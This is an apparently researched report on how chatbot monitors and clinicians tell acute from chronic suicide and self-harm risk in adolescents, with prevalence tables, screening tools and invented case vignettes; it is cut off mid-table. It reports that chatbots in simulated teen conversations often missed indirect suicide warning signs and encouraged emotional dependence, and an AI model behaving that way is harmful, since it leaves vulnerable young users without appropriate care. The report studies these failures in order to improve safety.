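# Acute and chronic signs of self-harm risk in young people's chatbot conversations

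## What a monitor of young people's chats is looking for

A chatbot monitor is software, usually supported by people, that checks what users write to a chatbot for signs of danger and triggers a response when it finds them. For teenage users, those dangers are mostly suicide and self-harm. Much of the vocabulary comes from clinical practice, where psychiatrists and crisis workers distinguish acute risk, the danger of a suicidal act within minutes to days, from chronic risk, a person's long-term tendency to become suicidal. A chat service faces a similar distinction. One message may point to danger tonight, while forty milder ones spread over three months may point to a slower problem, and it isn't obvious how to weigh the forty against the one.

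### The terms

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. It ranges from a passive wish to be dead, with no thought of acting on it, to active thoughts of killing oneself. A plan is a worked-out idea of how, when or where. Intent is the degree to which the person means to act. A person may have a plan they worked out years ago and don't intend to use, or may fully intend to die without having a plan. An attempt is an act that could injure the person, done with at least some wish to die, whether or not it does injure them.

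In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) place these on a spectrum, with preparation between intent and attempt. They add that people don't move along it in order. Someone can move toward crisis and back toward stability within a single conversation, so a judgement that was right at the tenth message may be out of date by the thirtieth.

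Self-harm means deliberately injuring oneself, with or without any wish to die. Clinicians call it non-suicidal self-injury when there is no such wish. The person usually wants relief from emotional pain that feels unbearable at that moment, and the act interrupts it. Self-harm is concentrated in adolescence. The usual explanation is that feelings get stronger and change faster around puberty, the ability to calm oneself down matures later, and a 14-year-old can't leave home, change schools or pay for a therapist. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots on simulated conversations with teenagers, points out that mental health problems also tend to start at this age. The usual explanation is plausible, but much harder to establish than the fact that self-harm is common among adolescents.

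Non-suicidal self-injury therefore differs from suicidal danger in its purpose, even where the acts look alike. A teenager may self-injure to get through the evening, without wanting to die. A monitor that treats every mention of self-harm as a suicidal emergency will usually be wrong. It still shouldn't ignore these mentions, because a fresh injury may need a doctor, and because Saltz and Leibowicz count past self-harm and past attempts among the most reliable indicators of later suicide risk. Unless the message contains something more urgent, a mention of self-harm is evidence about chronic risk.

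A risk factor is a characteristic associated with higher risk over months or years; the standard example is a past suicide attempt. A warning sign is a present change or behaviour that suggests danger soon, such as writing goodbye letters. A past attempt remains part of a person's history for life, so it doesn't help anyone judge when the person is in immediate danger, but goodbye letters do. Clinicians therefore rate acute and chronic risk separately.

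### Thoughts, attempts and deaths

The latest official US survey figures come from SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency for mental health and substance use, which surveyed more than 60,000 people aged 12 and over in 2025. Final death figures run a year behind. Panchal (2026), of the health policy organisation KFF, counted 1,478 adolescent suicides in 2024, down from 1,555 in 2023, in *5 Key Facts on Adolescent Mental Health and Substance Use Disorders*. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* (2026) gives the rate as 5.7 per 100,000. The count and rate together imply a population of about 26 million adolescents, which is consistent with the survey's 12-to-17 age group.

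| US adolescents, in one year | People | Per 100,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-suicidal self-harm (2025) | 2.8 million | 11,200 | SAMHSA |
| Serious thoughts of suicide (2025) | 2.6 million | 10,300 | SAMHSA |
| Made a suicide plan (2025) | 1.3 million | 5,100 | SAMHSA |
| Attempted suicide (2025) | 738,000 | 2,900 | SAMHSA |
| Died by suicide (2024) | 1,478 | 5.7 | Panchal; KFF |

In a given year, about one adolescent in ten thinks seriously about suicide, one in 35 attempts it, and one in 17,500 dies by suicide. For each death, roughly 500 adolescents report an attempt and 1,750 report serious thoughts. These figures come from slightly different years, but the mismatch has little effect. Using the 2024 survey's estimate of 700,000 adolescent attempts, reported in the American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026), lowers the 500 to about 470.

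A monitor can be designed to detect suicidal thoughts, which are common, or to identify the young people who will die by suicide, who are extremely rare. Most of the difficulty in designing one comes from the difference between these two tasks.

Suicide rates among young people vary widely by age. The American Association of Suicidology counts 487 deaths at ages 10 to 14, a rate of 2.3 per 100,000, and 2,106 at ages 15 to 19, a rate of 9.4. A service used mostly by 13-year-olds therefore has a much lower base rate than one used mostly by 18-year-olds. Panchal notes that serious thoughts of suicide are more common among girls, while deaths are more common among boys. If boys also write about suicidal thoughts less, a monitor that relies on written disclosures will detect more girls than boys, even though more boys die by suicide.

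The base rate to design around also depends heavily on the survey. In 2023, 9% of high school students told a national school survey that they had attempted suicide in the past year, around three times the SAMHSA figure. The surveys' age ranges and years differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap, and teenagers may well answer differently in a classroom than at home. Only 2% of the students reported an attempt with an injury that a doctor or nurse had to treat, so most teenage attempts probably never show up in a hospital. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, cite both numbers as a reason why hospital data undercount attempts. Even so, 12-to-17-year-olds made up a quarter of the 833,335 emergency visits for suspected attempts that the researchers identified from 2021 to 2025, more than any other age group.

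SAMHSA reports that adolescents' suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts have declined since 2021, and CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026), based on the school survey, shows all three lower in 2025 than in 2023. The improvement may have stalled. The Jed Foundation's *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health* points to a slight rise in all three among 12-to-17-year-olds between 2024 and 2025. Emergency visits for suspected suicide attempts in that age group also rose over the same year, from 73.3 to 78.9 per 10,000 visits.

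SAMHSA first asked adolescents about non-suicidal self-harm in 2025. In that survey, 11.2% reported it, 5.6% did not want to answer, and 2.9% were unsure whether they had done it. Those who were unsure represent 735,000 people, nearly as many as reported a suicide attempt. If that many teenagers can't classify their own behaviour on a confidential survey, software working from a few typed lines will sometimes fail to classify it too.

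### How many of them are telling a chatbot

*Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) summarizes several recent surveys. In one, 72% of teens had interacted with an AI companion, meaning a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. That figure is less useful here because it would include teens who tried one once out of curiosity. In another, 13% to 20% had turned to AI over emotional concerns within a two-month period in 2025. Other estimates are similar. Mock and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that nearly one in five US teens and young adults use AI for mental health advice, and Saltz and Leibowicz cite up to one in eight adolescents. The estimates presumably differ because the surveys covered different ages and worded their questions differently.

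A study that Moore and colleagues cite found that 63% of teens and young adults who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. This fits what adolescents say about ordinary treatment. More than 42% of those with a major depressive episode in the past year got no treatment. The Jed Foundation lists the main reasons given by adolescents who felt they needed treatment but went without it, including thinking they should cope alone (87%) and worrying that the information would not stay private (57%). For some of them, the chat log may be the only written record of the problem. They may also have chosen the chatbot because they believed no adult would read the conversation, which is a problem for anyone who builds a monitor.

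The best-known figure from inside a chatbot company is in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Both figures cover users of all ages, with no separate number for minors. The rate among minors could well be higher, since adolescents report suicide plans at almost three times the adult rate in the SAMHSA survey (5.1% against 1.8%). The weekly ChatGPT figure can't be compared directly with the survey's yearly rates, because the same person might appear in one week's logs or in thirty. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates might change materially.

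Still, the figure gives a sense of scale. On a service with a million weekly users, 0.15% is 1,500 people every week.

### The parts of a monitor

A full monitor has five parts, and messages pass through them roughly in order.

The first step is a classifier, a program that scores how strongly a message or stretch of conversation points to a category such as suicidal intent. Scoring each category separately helps because a mention of past self-harm and a plan to self-harm this weekend call for different responses. Someone then has to choose how high a score must be before it counts. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

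The second part is a store of past signals, which keeps earlier scores, summaries or the messages themselves attached to the user's account so that the monitor can connect one conversation with another. The monitor's look-back window is the stretch of past conversation it takes into account, which could be the last hour or the last year. The store also lets the monitor work out a baseline, the person's own usual level of a signal, and measure change against it.

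A rule turns scores into a decision. A simple rule might flag any message that scores above 0.9 out of 1. This produces a single-event flag, which marks a user or conversation because of one message or exchange. Another rule might flag a user who has ten messages above 0.4 within thirty days. This detects a longitudinal pattern, a signal that appears only when the monitor combines messages that would mean little alone.

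Next, a trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation before the service acts. This adds human judgement, but it takes time and money and gives the user less privacy. The last step is the action, which can range from showing a helpline number to contacting a parent or the emergency services. Companies differ a good deal on whom they alert and when.

Many monitors lack some of these. The measures in OpenAI's 2025 post include detecting distress, pointing people to helplines, rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models and suggesting breaks in long sessions. All four can run on the current conversation alone, without long-term storage or a reviewer.

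Chatbots can sometimes handle signs of risk in their own replies, but their record so far is poor. Mock and colleagues ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, some with a prompt that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety. The prompt cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time with or without the prompt. These rates may not carry over to real teenagers, but they make a reasonable case for a second system that only watches for risk.

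### Two cases

Both of these teenagers are invented, as are their scores.

Ruth is 15 and has used a chatbot for chemistry homework since September. She has written nothing about her mood in those five months. One Thursday night in February, she writes a single message saying that she has decided to end her life and has picked the day, then closes the app.

Callum is 16 and talks to an AI companion most nights. Over eleven weeks, 38 of his messages have touched on being worn out with life or on other people managing fine without him. He has mentioned once that he used to hurt himself. He has never described a plan, and when the chatbot asks, he replies that he wouldn't do anything. His sessions are getting longer and he mentions his friends less, which may be the start of emotional dependence, a reliance on the chatbot that crowds out other people.

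Suppose the classifier scores Ruth's message 0.96 and none of Callum's above 0.55. A rule that flags any message above 0.9 would flag Ruth within seconds but never flag Callum. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would flag him, along with many teenagers who had a bad day or pasted in song lyrics. A rule that counts milder messages over thirty days might flag Callum in his fourth week, but on its own it would miss Ruth, who has only one message to count. Even when a reviewer opens Callum's conversations, no particular night calls for a response, so it's unclear what the service should do or how soon.

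A user's history could also make a message seem more or less worrying. Ruth's five quiet months might be mildly reassuring, or they might only show that she used the chatbot for chemistry. If Callum sends the same message as Ruth in week twelve, his 38 earlier messages could make it more alarming. They could also lead a tired reviewer, or a rule tuned to his baseline, to dismiss it as more of the same.

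## How clinicians separate acute from chronic risk

A clinician who met Ruth and Callum in person would rate each person's acute and chronic risk separately. Clinicians first screen patients, then assess anyone who screens positive, judge the risk, and plan care to match it.

### Screening with the ASQ

The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) take about 20 seconds. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) began developing them in 2008 for young medical patients. According to NIMH's *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) Toolkit*, staff can use them with anyone aged 8 or over, and should ask a young patient's parent to step out first. If the parent refuses, or the child wants the parent to stay, the screening goes ahead anyway.

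TREKK's *Bottom line recommendations suicidal risk screening and assessment* lists four yes-or-no questions. Three are about the recent past: whether the patient has wished to be dead, has felt that they or their family would be better off if they were dead, and has had thoughts of killing themselves. The fourth is whether the patient has ever tried to kill themselves.

A yes to any of the first four questions, or a refusal to answer, makes the screen positive. The nurse then asks a fifth question, whether the patient is having thoughts of killing themselves right now. The NIMH (2022) instructions specify a different response to each result.

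| Answers | Result | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| No to all four | Negative | Nothing further, unless a clinician's own judgement overrides the result |
| Yes or a refusal on any of the four, then no to the fifth | Non-acute positive | A brief safety assessment, to decide whether the patient needs a full mental health evaluation |
| Yes or a refusal on any of the four, then yes to the fifth | Acute positive | A full evaluation at once; the patient stays until it is over, in sight of staff and away from dangerous objects |

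The question about past attempts has no time limit, so a 17-year-old who made an attempt at 13 and has been well since will screen positive at every visit for life. The fifth question keeps each of those visits from being treated as an emergency. Even a 20-second screen therefore roughly separates acute from chronic risk.

### The Columbia scale's ladder and its time windows

The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or C-SSRS, gives more detail. Researchers had often treated suicidal thoughts and suicidal acts as points on one continuum. Posner and colleagues (2011), in *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, describe a design that measures them separately. Thoughts go on a ladder of five rungs:

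1. a wish to be dead
2. thoughts of killing oneself, with nothing more specific
3. thoughts that include a method, without intent
4. some intent to act
5. intent together with a specific plan

The full scale also rates how intense the thoughts are, based on how often they come, how long they last, how well the person can control them, what deters the person from acting, and the person's reasons for having them. One teenager on the second rung may have a passing thought once a month, while another on the same rung has such thoughts for hours a day.

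The short screening version has one question for each of the five rungs and a sixth about behaviour. Every patient gets the first two. Those who say no to the second go straight to the sixth, so even patients who deny suicidal thoughts get the question about behaviour. It covers attempts, attempts that the person or somebody else stopped, and preparations such as writing a will or a goodbye letter.

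The 2026 form of Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* also separates recent risk from past risk. The clinician marks each level of suicidal thinking twice, once for the past month and once for the worst point in the patient's life. For suicidal behaviour, the clinician asks whether it ever happened and, if so, whether it happened in the past three months. The form includes the worst-point column because earlier research suggested that a person's worst suicidal thoughts may predict later suicide better than their current ones. Somebody who is calm this month but reached the fifth level two years ago will have very different marks in the two columns.

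The 2022 outpatient form from Columbia University adds a suggested response to each answer. The three lowest levels of severity lead to a mental health referral, and the top two lead to a consultation with a mental health clinician and patient safety precautions. Behaviour within the past three months also leads to a consultation and precautions, while older behaviour leads to a referral. An attempt fourteen weeks ago therefore calls for a milder response than the same attempt ten weeks ago. Some cutoff is necessary, although danger does not suddenly drop at three months.

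### The longer assessment

After a positive ASQ, the clinician talks with the patient. In NIMH's *Brief Suicide Safety Assessment* for outpatients aged 8 to 24, the clinician first thanks the patient for discussing their thoughts. The clinician then sees the young person alone if possible and asks how often the suicidal thoughts come, when they last came, whether there is a plan, and, on a scale from 0 to 10, how serious the patient is about acting on them. A detailed plan is more worrying than a vague one, especially if the patient could carry it out with what is at hand.

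The clinician then asks, for each past attempt, whether the patient wanted to die and whether they believed the act would kill them. The guide treats a young person's intent as being as important as the physical danger of what they did, presumably because teenagers can badly overestimate or underestimate that danger. Next, the clinician asks about mood, sleep, appetite, drugs and alcohol, bullying, trouble at home or school, suicide among people the patient knows, trusted adults, and reasons for living.

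The clinician then brings in the parent and asks what they have noticed, whether they know of earlier suicidal behaviour, and whether they feel comfortable keeping their child safe at home. At the end, the parent can speak in private. Parent and child can each report things the other doesn't know, and the parent can also describe changes the child won't mention.

The clinician and patient also write a safety plan, with the parent if possible. It lists steps for the next time the thoughts get bad: how to recognise that this is happening, what helps, whom to tell, which helpline to call, and how the family will secure dangerous items. It differs from a "safety contract", in which the patient promises not to act, which NIMH warns doesn't work and may falsely reassure everyone. The clinician also asks whether the patient thinks they need help to keep themselves safe. A yes is a reason to act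 immediately, but a patient who says no may still be at risk.

The assessment ends in one of four decisions: an emergency psychiatric evaluation, a further evaluation preferably within 72 hours, a non-urgent referral, or nothing more for now. The guide also suggests that, within 48 hours, a nurse phone everyone who screened positive.

### Two ratings instead of one

Clinicians have traditionally rated a patient's overall suicide risk as low, moderate or high. Psychiatric Times' *Suicide Risk Assessment and Management* (2019), by Nazem, Matarazzo and Wortzel, illustrates the problem with this through a patient they call Mr G. He has had suicidal thoughts for years, and they have lately got worse. His marriage and job are both in trouble, and he rates his intent at 3 out of 10. He is also talking openly and asking for help. His clinician may have to explain why she didn't hospitalise him if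 she writes "high", and will have to explain her rating if she writes "low" and he makes an attempt. So she writes "moderate", which is easy to defend but doesn't help anyone decide what to do next.

*Therapeutic risk management of the suicidal patient* (Wortzel, Homaifar and colleagues, 2014) proposed rating severity separately for acute and chronic risk. A research centre at the US Department of Veterans Affairs turned the idea into a table, and the 2019 joint guideline of the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense (VA/DoD) adopted it. Under this scheme, Mr G is at high chronic risk and intermediate acute risk.

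| Rating | Main criteria | Matching care |
|---|---|---|
| High acute | Suicidal thoughts with intent to die, and inability to stay safe without outside help. Common signs: a plan, a recent attempt or preparations, severe mental illness flaring up | Usually hospital, with direct observation until the patient reaches a secure unit |
| Intermediate acute | Suicidal thoughts, but able to stay safe without outside help. Preparations are usually absent | Consider hospital if inpatient treatment would help with the cause; otherwise frequent contact, regular reassessment and a safety plan |
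| Low acute | No current intent, no specific current plan, no recent preparations, and shared high confidence that the patient can stay safe | Primary care, with outpatient mental health treatment if needed |
| High chronic | Long-standing suicidal thoughts are the usual sign. Common factors: past attempts, lasting mental or physical illness, addiction, chronic pain, poor coping, unstable life, few reasons for living | Routine mental health care, safety plan, repeated screening, training in coping skills |
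| Intermediate chronic | Similar illnesses, but with enough coping skills, stability and reasons for living to get through a crisis | Routine mental health care and a safety plan |
| Low chronic | Few problems, or serious illness with plenty of support; has come through past stress without suicidal thoughts | Care as needed |

The criteria for acute risk are close to a set of rules. Low acute risk requires all four conditions, so a patient who denies any plan or intent still can't be rated low if the family has serious doubts about their safety. High acute risk requires both intent and an inability to stay safe. A patient with some intent who can still follow a safety plan is rated intermediate, as Mr G is. The guideline warns that patients at intermediate and high acute risk can look much alike, and that the only difference may be that the intermediate patient lacks intent because they have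 a reason to live.

Clinicians can judge intent from a patient's behaviour as well as from what the patient says. In a version of the table for clinicians at the University of Washington, *Suicide Risk Assessment and Documentation* (Sung and Focht, 2023) counts actions such as saying goodbye to people or giving away possessions as evidence of intent, even if the patient denies it.

The criteria for chronic risk are much looser. They list factors but don't set a number that makes a patient high risk, and high-risk and intermediate-risk patients can have the same illnesses, differing mainly in the strengths that offset them. Two careful clinicians could easily disagree about the chronic risk of someone with one past attempt, a supportive family and a chaotic school record, though they would probably agree more often about whether that person has a suicide plan for that night.

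### Why a long history alone doesn't call for hospital

A patient at high chronic but low acute risk may, for example, have made several suicide attempts and had suicidal thoughts most weeks for years. According to the table, clinicians should still send this patient home, with regular appointments.

Hospital treatment helps with acute risk because it keeps the patient safe while the danger lasts and treats whatever is driving it. When acute risk is low, the hospital has no present danger to contain. Past attempts stay in the patient's record, so if they were enough to justify admission, the patient could never leave. Treatment for the depression, better ways of coping and a steadier life might lower the chronic risk, but these take months and mostly happen outside the hospital.

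Admission can also do harm. Sung and Focht's checklist of reasons not to choose more intensive care includes the risk that it may disrupt a treatment that is working or damage the patient's trust in the therapist. Mr G's clinicians imagine that an earlier admission didn't help him and that another would strain his finances and family. Wortzel and colleagues present the two ratings partly as a way to avoid unnecessary admissions among people with chronic suicidal thoughts, while still identifying when a clinician should hospitalise someone against their will.

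All of this depends on the low acute rating being accurate and remaining so for a while. *The Brief Suicide Cognitions Scale* cites studies that questioned people repeatedly in daily life and found that suicidal thinking varied widely from hour to hour. This is a good reason to prepare a safety plan before anyone needs it, and according to the table, patients at high chronic risk should have one even when they are calm.

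### Fluid vulnerability theory

Fluid vulnerability theory, which the psychologist M. David Rudd proposed in 2006, offers an explanation, which the table does not, for why risk has two parts. The theory holds that each person has a baseline level of risk, which depends on fairly stable factors such as genetics, past trauma and temperament. Crises add to this baseline when something triggers what Rudd calls the suicidal mode, in which thoughts, feelings, bodily arousal and behaviour all push the person towards suicide. The trial protocol *Web-Based Eye Movement Desensitization and Reprocessing for Adults With Suicidal Ideation* describes this mode as time-limited, with triggers that can be external or internal.

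A high baseline makes crises more likely and, on this account, also makes a person more likely to act during one. Crises may also raise the baseline. According to *First- and Second-Generation Psychological Theories of Suicidal Behaviour*, each activation of a mode makes the next one easier to set off. If that is right, the same argument at home could set off a crisis in a teenager who has already had several, but not in one who hasn't.

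Bryan and Rudd (2016), in *The Importance of Temporal Dynamics in the Transition From Suicidal Thought*, illustrate the theory with Jim, an invented man who dies by suicide on a Monday. Most of his risk factors were present on Sunday too, and probably a month before, so they can't explain the timing. Bryan and Rudd draw two possible histories of his risk over 39 weeks. In the first, his risk fluctuates but is mostly high, and it is falling in the last weeks. In the second, it stays low and fairly flat until it rises sharply in the final two weeks. A measurement in week 1 would have been a useful warning only in the first history. One in week 17 would have been little use in either, and one in the last two weeks would have been very useful in both.

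A straight trend line misses most of this, so Bryan and Rudd model the change from each week to the next instead. If x is this week's risk score, their equation for the first history is

change by next week = 1.548 − 0.301x

The change is zero at a score of about 5.1. Above that the score tends to fall and below it to rise, closing about 30% of the gap each week. That resting point is the baseline. The second history needs a curve:

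change by next week = 0.536 + 0.111x − 0.456x² + 0.106x³

Here the change is zero at about 1.6 and 3.6. The score drifts back toward 1.6 unless it passes 3.6, after which it climbs faster and faster. This Jim has a low baseline and a tipping point, but for months nobody watching his weekly scores would have much reason to suspect the tipping point. The data are invented, so they illustrate the theory but are not evidence for it. The curve also doesn't show how crises end, because past the tipping point it only goes up.

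Evidence from real patients is limited. *Temporal Dynamics in Suicide* (2025), a short review from the American Board of Professional Psychology, reports that low-risk people tend to settle in one state, while high-risk people swing between a calmer baseline and brief periods of higher risk. It cites two papers for this, but its reference list describes one as a study protocol, which is a plan for research. The pattern is plausible and fits the table well, but it's probably too early to treat it as established.

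"Back to normal" therefore means different things for different people. A patient who returns from a crisis to a high baseline risk is out of acute danger but still at considerable long-term risk. An on-call doctor who has never met her needs to know what her usual week looks like, or he may mistake an ordinary bad day for an emergency, or the reverse.

### Comparing patients with others and with themselves

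In *Reformulating Suicide Risk Formulation*, Pisani, Murrie and Silverman (2015) would drop labels such as "high risk". That label might mean that a patient will more likely than not die by suicide, or only that their risk is above the general population's, and these call for very different responses. Clinicians also tend to decide whether to send someone home and then choose a label that justifies the decision. Pisani and colleagues think separating long-term from short-term risk is a clear improvement but not enough to base a plan on, so they ask clinicians to make four judgements.

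- **Risk status** compares the patient with a stated group of people, such as other patients at the same clinic.
- **Risk state** compares the patient now with the same patient at an earlier time.
- **Available resources** are the people and supports that the patient could actually use in a crisis.
- **Foreseeable changes** are events that could quickly make things worse or better.

Their example is a 54-year-old man whose family doctor sends him to an emergency department after a routine questionnaire. He has a past attempt, drinks most days, and has been in turmoil since discovering his wife's affair. His risk status is higher than the general population's, similar to that of depressed outpatients at the same hospital, and lower than that of the patients it usually admits. His risk state is worse than before the affair but no worse than in recent months, and he was sent in that day only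 because somebody had asked him. The trainee doctor had been ready to discharge him with some phone numbers. When questioned by his supervisor, the trainee names two resources, the patient's wife and family doctor, and several foreseeable changes, such as the wife leaving. The team then makes a plan for each.

Status and state overlap with chronic and acute risk but are not the same. Someone can be at low acute risk by the table's criteria and still be clearly worse than a month ago, which a clinician can see only by comparing them with their own past. The table also leaves out foreseeable changes. The family and the next doctor can learn what to watch for from a note like "this could change quickly if his wife leaves", but not from the label "high chronic risk".

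Pisani and colleagues think their comparisons are easier to make reliably than predictions, but acknowledge that nobody had tested this. *Assessment of suicide risk in mental health practice* (2022), which Silverman later wrote with Hawton, Lascelles and colleagues, argues more broadly for replacing prediction with an understanding of the individual patient. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* describes a health service that adopted Pisani's method and found after a year that staff used it only for patients on its suicide prevention programme, partly because the method didn't address risks other than suicide. The service had to widen it to cover violence and vulnerability too.

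A clinician can use the table to decide how urgent the situation is and Pisani's four judgements to decide what to put in the plan.

### One patient at two dates

Josie is a fictional 16-year-old who has had depression since she was 13 and attempted suicide at 14. Suicidal thoughts have come and gone most weeks since. She splits her time between parents who barely speak to each other. She plays bass in a school band and is close to her younger brother.

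On 4 March Josie sees a doctor about a knee injury, and a nurse gives her the ASQ. She answers yes about recent suicidal thoughts and a past attempt, but no about current thoughts, so the screen is positive but not acute. On the Columbia scale she is at level 2 for the past month and level 5 for her worst point, two years ago. In the longer assessment she describes thoughts that last a few minutes, about once a week. She has no plan, has prepared nothing, and rates her seriousness at 0 out of 10. Her mother knew about the attempt but not that the thoughts had continued. All three are confident that Josie can use a safety plan.

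Josie meets all four conditions for low acute risk. Her chronic risk is harder to rate because her brother and the band are strengths, and a colleague might argue for intermediate. The doctor decides on high because the thoughts have lasted for years and her last serious crisis ended in an attempt. Borrowing from Pisani, the doctor also notes that her state is about the same as it has been all year, and that losing the band or moving could quickly make things worse. Josie goes home with the safety plan and a referral for therapy, and the nurse phones two days later.

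On 22 April Josie's mother brings her back. The school has suspended her and the band has replaced her in the same week. Josie says she is having suicidal thoughts now. She has intent and a plan, wrote goodbye letters two days ago, and rates her seriousness at 8. When asked, she says she needs help to keep herself safe.

| | 4 March | 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| ASQ | Non-acute positive | Acute positive |
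| Columbia scale, past month | Second rung | Fifth rung |
| Suicidal behaviour in past three months | None | Goodbye letters |
| Able to stay safe without outside help | Yes | No |
| Acute risk | Low | High |
| Chronic risk | High | High |
| Care | Home, safety plan, therapy | Constant observation, emergency evaluation, probably admission |

Her chronic rating is the same on both dates because her history has hardly changed in seven weeks. The reasons for her hospital admission are all in the acute half. The note about the band gave her mother something to look out for, which a single overall rating, probably "moderate" in March, would not have done.

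Suppose instead that in April the thoughts had become daily but there were no letters, her seriousness was 3, and she had told her mother herself and agreed to follow the plan. Her acute risk would then be intermediate. She might go home with an appointment every few days, or spend a short time in hospital if the doctor thought inpatient treatment would help. The choice would depend heavily on how much the doctor believed her when she said she could stay safe.

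### Tools for adults and tools for teenagers

Josie's doctor used some tools that researchers had designed for people her age and others that they hadn't.

| Tool | Original setting | What exists for adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| ASQ | Young medical patients; the main youth study covered ages 10 to 21 | Made for them; validation in adults came later |
| Brief Suicide Safety Assessment, youth version | Patients aged 8 to 24 | Made for them, with a parent interview |
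| Columbia scale | Clinical trials; the 2011 paper used two adolescent samples and one adult | Child wording and a youth checklist |
| Acute and chronic table | Care of veterans and service members | Clinicians have to translate the adult criteria |
| Fluid vulnerability theory | General theory, with much of the research in military groups | Some studies tracking high-risk adolescents |
| Pisani's formulation | Training of psychiatrists, with a middle-aged patient as the example | Usable as it stands, with other adolescents as the comparison group |

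A workgroup of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry recommended a three-step pathway for young people in medical settings, with the ASQ as the first step and the brief safety assessment as the second, according to the Academy of Consultation-Liaison Psychiatry's *ASQ Toolkit “Can Play a Key Role” in Suicide Prevention*.

The Columbia scale has needed more adapting. On the child form of Columbia University's *Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)*, the question about intent is whether killing themselves was something the child might do, even if they weren't completely sure. This is a lower threshold than the adult question about having some intention of acting, and probably more realistic for a 12-year-old. The youth checklist in Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) Risk Assessment* adds bullying, truancy, running away, a peer's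 suicide, expulsion, and rejection by a parent. It lists school, sport and living with family as possible protective factors.

The table is the weakest fit for young people. The 2019 guideline covered service members, veterans and the dependents of service members, but the Military Health System's *Clinical Practice Guideline Updated for Service Members and Veterans at Risk* (2024) describes the guideline that replaced it as guidance for adult patients. Arnold's summary of the new guideline, *Assessment and Management of Patients at Risk for Suicide* (2025), adds that clinicians are expected to sort patients by level of risk even though no tool does so reliably.

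The acute criteria mostly apply to teenagers unchanged, because intent, a plan and preparations mean roughly the same thing for teenagers as for adults. The ability to stay safe without outside help is harder to judge, since most 16-year-olds depend on adults for nearly everything. The chronic criteria need more adapting. Trouble at school has to replace marginal employment, and unstable housing may mean moving between parents' homes every week. Many chronic factors also take years to build up, so a low chronic rating for a 13-year-old may partly reflect a short history.

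## How well clinical assessment predicts suicidal acts

Nobody can reliably predict which patients will attempt suicide or die by it. Clinical assessment can sort patients into groups that later attempt suicide at very different rates, but even in the highest-risk group, most people make no attempt during the months of follow-up. A chat monitor modeled on the clinical scheme has the same limit.

### Fifty years of risk factors

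*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies that measured possible risk factors and then followed people to see who became suicidal. The studies gave 3,428 estimates of how well a risk factor predicted later suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome. No category of risk factor predicted much better than the others, and prediction had not improved in fifty years. In a summary for clinical psychologists, Franklin and Ribeiro explain that random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and that no known risk factor is right much more than 60% of the time.

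This result is damning for checklists of risk factors, but it mainly concerns chronic risk. Most of the studies tested one factor at a time, and the average study lasted nearly ten years. A researcher might record a 15-year-old's past attempt and look for another by age 25. Such a study can't show whether goodbye letters predict an attempt this week. Melzer (2024), in *Suicide Crisis Syndrome*, describes how the poor results led several researchers to argue for studying acute warning signs instead.

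### What a "high risk" label is worth

The positive predictive value, the share of patients labelled high-risk who later have the predicted outcome, is the useful number for a clinician deciding whom to treat. In *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, Carter, Milner and colleagues (2018) pooled this value across 70 studies of questionnaires, biological tests and statistical scores. Follow-up ranged from under six months to over ten years and was most often one year. Of the patients labelled high-risk, 5.5% died by suicide and 26.3% later harmed themselves.

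In the better-designed studies, the self-harm figure fell to 16.1%. A separate review, which did not sort patients by label, had found that about 16% repeat self-harm. This suggests that the label added almost nothing in the better-designed studies. Newer scores built from statistical models reached 38.7%, but most studies of these scores had a high risk of bias. Only four of the 70 studies covered adolescents alone.

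Clinical assessment predicts suicide poorly partly because suicide is rare, and better questions won't change that. Carter and colleagues repeat a calculation by Pokorny, who studied psychiatric inpatients. It assumes that 500 in every 100,000 patients die by suicide in a year, and that an imaginary test is right 99% of the time, both for those who will die and for those who won't. The test flags 495 of the 500, but also 995 of the other 99,500, so only a third of the people it flags will die by suicide. With a more realistic test, which catches half the deaths and wrongly flags a tenth of everyone else, the share is about 2%. The suicide rate among US adolescents is almost 90 times lower than among Pokorny's inpatients, so a far smaller share of the adolescents flagged by the same tests would die by suicide.

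### The ASQ in emergency departments

Attempts are less rare, and two large American studies have tested how well the ASQ predicts which young people will return in a crisis or attempt suicide.

In *Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk*, DeVylder, Ryan and colleagues (2019) used the records of 15,003 patients aged 8 to 18 at one Baltimore hospital's emergency department. At first, nurses mainly screened patients with psychiatric or behavioural problems, but later they screened nearly everyone aged 10 or over. The researchers checked which patients returned within three months with suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

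Brent, Horowitz and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents*, followed 2,740 patients aged 12 to 17 from 15 emergency departments. Three months later, interviewers phoned the adolescents and their parents and asked about attempts. Of the adolescents, 163 (5.9%) had made at least one attempt.

In the table, sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome who had screened positive on the ASQ, and specificity is the share of people without the outcome who had screened negative.

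| Sample | Outcome within three months | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
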